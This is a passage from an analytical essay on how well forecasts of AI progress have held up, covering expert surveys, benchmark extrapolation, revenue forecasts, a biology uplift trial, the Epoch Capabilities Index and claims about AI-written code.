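Todd's two steps are nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81. The last three rows have identical gains in log-odds, but the middle one adds twice as many points as the others. When a test is very hard for a system, most problems are far beyond its ability, so a small improvement lets it solve only a few more. In the middle of the range, many problems are borderline, so the same improvement adds many points. Near the top, few points are left to gain.

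If a system starts at 2 percent on a mathematics test and its odds of answering correctly grow by a factor of 2.25 every few months, its next eight scores are about 4, 9, 19, 34, 54, 73, 86 and 93 percent. A forecaster who sees only the first two steps and extends them in a straight line will expect about 31 percent after eight steps. That forecast is more than 60 points too low, even though the system improved at a constant rate in log-odds.

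Using log-odds to measure ability also assumes that the chance of solving a problem follows a particular S-shaped curve as a system improves. This is a standard model in testing, but it describes real benchmarks only roughly because problems vary in difficulty and faulty answer keys limit the maximum score. A forecaster who extrapolates log-odds has to assume as well that progress will continue at the same rate.

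Todd was wrong about the shape of the curve, but he also expected much slower progress along it. His two forecasts implied that log-odds would rise by about 1.1 a year between the end of 2026 and 2030. The score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026, which is an increase in log-odds of about 3.2 in nine months, or 4.2 a year. Even if the 2025 score should have been 69 percent, the rate was about 2.6 a year.

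### Forecasts about unsolved problems

Many forecasters expected AI to take much longer to answer open research questions in mathematics than to solve benchmark problems, whose answers are already known. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. These are a short list of the hardest problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.

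LEAP asked for the chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving one by 2040, an easier standard than solving it alone. The median expert said 60 percent. The most optimistic quarter said at least 81 percent, and the least optimistic quarter said 30 percent or less. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights".

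In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that the result hasn't been formally validated and validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such a breakthrough in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, had called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt looks better than Marcus for now, but mathematicians haven't finished checking the proof.

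Todd also says that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, which goes further than the evidence so far. The claim comes from OpenAI, which, according to TNW, published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model on 6 October. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even when a Lean proof passes, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the question was important.

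If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, the event came roughly 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd's forecast of 7 percent is easier to score than a median, and in that case it would earn a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. If the proof fails, Todd will have been right only if AI solves none of the problems by December 2027.

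## Surveys in which the wording of the question moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outdo people at everything. One group was asked about every task, and its combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group was asked about every occupation, and its combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, and AI Impacts assigned them at random, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the way it asked.

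### Who answered

AI Impacts has run this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it invited every author it could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and it offered each respondent $50. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 invitations reached a working address and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 percent.

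The 85 percent who didn't respond may think differently. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong views about the dangers of AI no special reason to take part. Of the people who started the survey, 95 percent finished it. A similarly sized survey of AI researchers by another team had a response rate of 4 percent.

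Her team also looked up details about people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited, and they expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date, but an error of that size is small compared with 69 years.

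### From three numbers to one date

Half of the researchers gave the number of years within which they thought the event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations).

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, so that they could estimate what chance the person would give for any other year. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that person *i* gives to the event by year *t*, the combined forecast of *n* people is the plain average:

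*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

For the question about tasks, this average reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. The forecast was wide, but people usually quote only the second date.

### Why the two dates should be close

The first question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

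A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, including surgery, unless an occupation is more than its tasks. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than machines that can do every task. If the chance of such machines by 2047 is 50 percent, the chance of full automation by then should be at least as high, but respondents asked about occupations put it below 20 percent.

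The survey also asked about particular tasks, and there is a smaller contradiction in those answers. The combined forecast for machines solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was 27 years, but the forecast for machines being able to do every task, which would include solving those problems, was 24 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or answered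 about adoption despite the instructions.

The disruption clause can't explain much of the difference. If the chance by 2047 is 50 percent without a disruption and below 20 percent overall, the chance of avoiding a disruption must be below 40 percent. The researchers would have had to think a major setback to science within 24 years was more likely than not.

It seems more plausible that the earlier questions affected the answer. People who have just been thinking about the job that is hardest to automate may base their date for the automation of all jobs on that one. The jobs people named also count somewhat against the idea that they were worried about physical work, because the most common category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77.

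### The same gap in every round

The gap has appeared each time, though it has narrowed since 2022.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 | More than 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2024 dates in the table come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

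Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date moved 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. The survey grew from two venues to six in that time, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is a likelier cause.

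The 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published, and they predate the olympiad gold medals of July 2025. Portfolio also reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. If those researchers expect faster progress than researchers elsewhere, as the heads of their companies do, the field's average forecast is earlier than 2042.

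### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers asked to name years gave earlier dates than researchers asked to name probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's answers put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both versions of the question with equal weight.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists raw answers that show the effect clearly. When the survey asked how long it would take to reach a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 20 years. When it asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30 percent, and the median reached 50 percent only when the question asked about 40 years.

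One possible reason is that people asked for a year have to assume the event will happen, while people asked for a chance can answer zero. At least 15 percent of those asked for the chance of full automation within 50 years answered zero. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate. But the change of opinion after 2022 was too large for the wording to explain. Even the wording that produced the later forecast gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in the 2022 survey.

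### How the averaging changes the result

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to find out how much the published dates depended on the statistics. He began with the gamma distributions fitted to each person's answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a person's answers. One researcher gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

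The choice between a mean and a median mattered much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by some year at 0, 0, 5, 60 and 90 percent. Their mean is 31 percent and their median is 5 percent. The real answers about occupations were similarly lopsided for 2040 and 2060, with most people near zero and a few much higher. Most people were nearly certain that full automation would have happened by 2500, but a minority who doubted it held the mean down. The median therefore starts lower than the mean and ends higher, so using it makes the group look more certain about the date.

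Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because a few people gave such large numbers that the mean wait for a 90 percent chance of full automation was about a million years.

Adamczewski also treated tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and gave them equal weight.

| Method | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
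| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

The combined date of 2073 is 26 years later than the well-known one, but both are defensible summaries of the same answers. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

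He is much more confident that any summary should show how far the researchers disagree. By his method, a quarter of them gave less than a 1 percent chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. The published chart instead showed a narrow band around the average, which measures how precisely the survey estimated the average opinion. This band shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much. Readers who mistook it for the researchers' own uncertainty would be far too confident. A band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

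Readers also tend to see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Seven papers are a small sample, but someone who knew the survey only through the six would not learn that its date for occupations is in the next century.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

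In 2025 LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. LEAP asked its experts what percentage of panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario was closest to reality. On average they expected 23 percent to choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent to choose the slow one. The institute first reported the 23 percent as the chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

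The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario is different from how likely the expert thinks the scenario is, just as a candidate expected to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election. An expert who answers 23 percent for the rapid scenario might feel sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel will choose it, and so give it almost no chance of being the most popular choice. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23 percent chance that everyone chooses it and a 77 percent chance that nobody does. The answer therefore doesn't show how likely either expert thinks the scenario is.

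The institute corrected its report in late 2025 after readers pointed this out, but the old version had already spread. That December, the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still reported that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance". Even the corrected figure needs careful interpretation, because a panelist who chooses the rapid scenario is saying that it fits better than the other two, and some of its details could still be wrong.

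### What has to happen before AGI counts

LEAP asked about AGI directly in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

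These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on that. Someone with these views would put the chance of AGI this century at 80 percent, and the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Their overall chance would reach 50 percent around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent.

The definition is also demanding. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. An AI that could do nearly all office work would not qualify if it fell short in one profession or cost six times as much as human workers.

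Metaculus, the public forecasting site, instead uses a fixed list of tests for each of its two best-known questions about general AI. The easier question includes an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge, and the harder one requires a robot that can assemble a model car. An AI could therefore meet LEAP's standard, which leaves out physical work, years before it met the harder Metaculus one. The two dates can't be compared without checking what each question requires, and the Metaculus date may change because of news about robots as much as news about reasoning.

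### Ranges that cannot all be right

All of these problems concern the date a group gives, but the range around it can also be wrong. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked for 90 percent intervals instead of single numbers. One question asked what share of competitors in a well-known programming contest the best publicly available AI would beat. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that the readers' ranges for this question were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

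This can be known before 2027 because ranges that don't overlap can't all be right. Suppose three people predict that the AI will beat 30 to 50 percent of participants, 60 to 75 percent, and 85 to 95 percent. At most one of them can be right, whereas three well-calibrated people would average 2.7 correct ranges out of three over many such questions. With hundreds of ranges, the most that can be right is the largest number that contain the same value. On Carlini's question, that was no more than half of them.

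One such question is not enough to show that the group was overconfident, because people who got 50 percent on it could still reach 90 percent overall by averaging about 91 percent on the other 29. But Carlini writes that the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions. He saw it both in readers who expected AGI soon and in those who thought language models would never be useful. They could have given wider ranges, and anyone unsure about the contest could have answered 0 to 100 percent.

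The result resembles the older quiz experiments on overprecision, which can identify the people whose ranges were too narrow but need questions with known answers. Carlini's comparison works without knowing the answer, but it applies only to the group as a whole, and a reader who gave a wide range may have done nothing wrong. At most half of the ranges can turn out to be right, and the share could be much lower.

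The researchers AI Impacts surveyed do better on this test than Carlini's readers. Those who named years for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance were in effect giving an 80 percent interval. For machines that can do every task, Adamczewski's figures show that at least 15 percent of the intervals ended within 15 years of the survey, while at least another 15 percent began 20 or more years after it. Both groups can't be right, so at least 15 percent of the intervals must miss. But 80 percent intervals should miss one time in five, so this doesn't prove that the researchers' ranges were too narrow. The true share of misses may be much higher, but nobody can count them until such machines exist.

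## Forecasts for 2025: test scores compared with revenue and risk

In the winter of 2024–25, 421 people predicted how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual best score was 40.7 percent. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual total was $30.4 billion.

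### Who answered

The website AI Digest ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. Several well-known AI researchers published their answers, which may have led some of their followers to take part.

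Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organizers, found that 73 percent of respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, but 80 percent of those had five years or less. The organizers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents named 2030 or earlier, and 90 percent named 2040 or earlier. In AI Impacts' survey of published researchers from the same winter, the corresponding date was 2042, though AI Impacts asked about every task, not only cognitive ones. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents put the chance of such machines having extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction, above 10 percent.

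Most of these people were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly, so their median forecasts don't show what experts in general believed. But if even this group underestimated AI on some measure, most other people probably did too.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80 percent intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
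| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

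On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a system that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.

Across all seven questions, about 77 percent of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80 percent that good calibration requires. Carlini's readers did much worse. Revenue was the clear exception, since 47 of 111 intervals missed. Only 111 to 149 people gave an interval on each question, and they may be more careful than those who didn't.

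### Why the benchmark forecasts came close

Respondents could extend the trend from recent scores on every benchmark, but the FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3 exceeded it before 2025 began. The median forecast made afterward was about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups gave a median of 40 percent, which fell between their separate medians.

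The scores are also less comparable than they look. OpenAI measured the 24 percent itself, but the outcome was based on Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored about 18.7 percent. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of the seven problems, and nobody had run some of the strongest models of late 2025 on them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

The largest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench. Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others said the tasks were hard without considering how fast scores were rising. The organizers had also given respondents an outdated record of 35 percent as the starting value, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. The forecast rise from 35 to 62 percent triples the odds of solving a task. Tripling the odds from 45 percent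 gives 71 percent, which would have closed nearly half the gap to the actual score of 82 percent.

### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The revenue question had the same problem. Binksmith and colleagues asked for annualized revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The starting total of $4.7 billion was $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, but OpenAI's figure was from August 2024. By the end of that year OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, a total of about $6.4 billion even without xAI.

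Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still $11.2 billion below actual revenue, which grew by a factor of 4.75.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting value that respondents saw. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, and this error splits into two parts:

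30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40.

The outdated baseline and the underestimate of growth therefore contributed about equally. A forecaster can avoid the first error by checking the date on a figure, but to avoid the second, respondents would have had to expect growth well above the rates they were extrapolating.

Some respondents may have forecast too low because they misread the question as asking for total 2025 revenue, which is lower than the annualized figure for December when revenue is rising. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to classify. Misreading probably wasn't the main cause of the low forecasts.

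A test score also can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how far a forecast can fall short, whereas revenue has no such limit. A forecaster told that a benchmark would be "mostly solved" could have guessed 80 percent and been close, but one told that "revenue will grow very fast" could have guessed $15 billion or $50 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had underestimated algorithmic progress, came third in the survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Respondents underestimated some real-world measures, but they overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected that share to more than quadruple, and it rose only slightly.

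### Forecasting a company's risk ratings

The organizers also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65 percent chance that the rating for autonomous action would do the same. Both ratings rose. Respondents gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high.

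The outcome for that third rating is less clear. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would not be able to resolve the question. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard. Even if the event happened, a forecast of 30 percent was only a modest error. The rating also depends on how cautious the company is and how it words its rules, so a forecaster has to predict those as well as the technology.

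### What one year reveals about AGI dates

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks no more accurately than people who expected such machines later. Their average score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39); a gap at least this large would be common even if the two groups were equally accurate.

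The groups did disagree about benchmark scores. On FrontierMath, for example, people who expected AGI sooner tended to predict higher scores. But people who expect the same scores can still disagree about AGI if some of them think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the organizers, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ mainly on how much benchmark results reveal about progress towards AGI.

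The results for 2025 therefore give little reason to trust one group more than the other about when AGI will arrive. To settle that disagreement, researchers need evidence about whether systems that do well on tests are also useful outside them.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Biology allows a direct comparison because researchers have tested models of the same generation both on written questions and in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most expected it would take until after 2030 for AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in experiments. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

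The median expert had also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, but at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team on the test.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such models helped beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, including o3, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

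The result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. If two more people with AI had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

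Other results from the trial are more favourable to AI. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling data from all tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with more successes. It suggests that AI helped somewhat but doesn't rule out no effect.

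In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before learning them.

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

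Forecasters had underestimated AI on the virology test, but they overestimated how many beginners would succeed with its help in the trial. At the forecast success rate of 27 percent, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The trial is much weaker evidence on whether forecasters also overestimated the benefit of AI, because their medians implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's interval.

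The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, even for people working without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but their median is uncertain because there were only 17 of them.

Who was asking the questions helps explain the difference between the test and the trial. Experts wrote the virology test in technical language and included the details that mattered. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were no more successful on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

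After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted a success rate of 7 percent with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those increases are small for such a long period, and forecasters had already expected progress on the virology test to come later than it did. The trial can't show what beginners could do with the models of late 2026, which are much stronger on most benchmarks.

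### Combining benchmarks into an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one way to measure how much stronger AI models have become. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models even after individual benchmarks saturate. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded it.

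The index relies on models with scores on several of the same benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark mostly fail another, the second must be harder. Once researchers know how the two benchmarks relate, they can compare a model tested only on the easier one with a model tested only on the harder one.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

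1 / (1 + e^(−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))),

where *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*ᵦ is its slope. A statistical program estimates all three from the known scores, without using release dates or computing power. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The log-odds of success are *α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ), so each extra point of capability adds the same amount to them.

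The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult on this scale, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 25 percent on ARC-AGI and 39 percent on WeirdML, while one at 150 should score about 72 and 59 percent. The same improvement adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, so someone who followed only one of these tests would misjudge how much the models had improved.

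Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Changes in the rate of growth are meaningful, even though a single score means nothing by itself. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. In an earlier analysis of the best score from any kind of model, Epoch AI found that growth had sped up by 90 percent in April 2024.

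Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is good evidence that AI has improved faster on the kinds of tasks in the index, but the acceleration may not extend to other tasks. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

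A single score also doesn't show differences between skills. On Epoch AI's separate indices, Astra had the highest mathematics score, 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would raise their ECI more than it improved their general ability.

The ECI contains no data on prices, customers or the quality of finished work, so it can't show whether AI's economic effects have accelerated too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 report in which the organization tried six models on its own work tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. One employer's standard is a narrow test, and a model can save people time without meeting it, but the result shows that the highest ECI score is not enough to replace a member of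 staff.

### Adoption as a measure

Adoption by firms is more closely tied to economic effects because someone has to decide that AI is worth using. Adoption can lag behind capability for years, as it has in radiology.

Adoption can also rise quickly while the index barely moves. Between April and August 2026, the share of new mathematics papers whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4 to 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. From late April to early August, the best ECI score rose by less than one point. Mathematicians may have been catching up with earlier improvements, or the models may have improved more in mathematics than in general. Some authors may also have used AI earlier without saying so.

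The share of firms that use AI doesn't measure how much they use it. A company where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI for most of its programming. Unlike revenue, the share also has a ceiling. If 40 percent of firms already paid for AI, the number of paying firms could grow at most 2.5-fold. For revenue from firms to grow 4.75-fold, as the three companies' total did in 2025, the average customer would have to spend almost twice as much even if every firm paid.

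Much of the growth in AI use may therefore happen inside firms that surveys already count as users. In an extreme example, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) had recently been doubling about every month. A count of firms that use AI would not have changed, because it would already have included OpenAI.

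## Programming: test scores, shares of code and controlled trials

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", "I think we'll be there in three to six months." The six months ended in September 2025. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote between 70 and 90 percent of the company's code, while researchers estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new functions in one popular programming language in the United States.

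In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei also makes a second, more hedged forecast, that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He gave no probability for either forecast, though in the same conversation he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure. His forecast therefore covered only the writing of code, which is one part of a programmer's job, as reading scans is one part of a radiologist's.

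### Whose code he meant

Amodei didn't say whether he meant code at Anthropic, at leading technology firms or everywhere. Most of the company figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. The first and last Anthropic figures come from the company's post *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Company | Date | Share of code written by AI | Who reported it |
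|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | The company |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% | Satya Nadella, its chief executive |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny, head of its coding tool, Claude Code |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70% to 90% | A company spokesperson |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% of merged code | The company |

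The forecast came closest to being right at Anthropic itself, where 90 percent was the top of the spokesperson's range four months after the deadline. The second forecast fell due in March 2026, and two months later the company claimed only "more than 80%". If the true share had been close to 100 percent, the company would probably have said so. Cherny's higher figure may describe the engineers around him, since he also said he had not written any code himself for more than two months.

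At other leading firms, the forecast had probably not come true by September 2025. Microsoft's share would have had to triple in five months to reach 90 percent. Nolan reports a similar share for Salesforce, but for OpenAI cites only one pseudonymous researcher, who says he no longer writes code. Firms that adopted AI eagerly did reach 90 percent later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that labelled almost none of its code changes as AI-authored in early 2025 and about 90 percent by April 2026, seven months after Amodei's deadline.

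The forecast was far too high if it was about all code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-generated functions in the language Python and applied it to more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. This produced the 29 percent estimate for the United States, and the share was lower in other countries. The data must be somewhat older than the paper, which was published in January 2026, but the share would have had to triple to reach 90 percent.

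In January 2026 Amodei made the broader forecast that AI might do most or all of software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months. The twelve months end in January 2027, and "most or all" is as open to dispute as "the code" was.

### Incentives and honest mistakes

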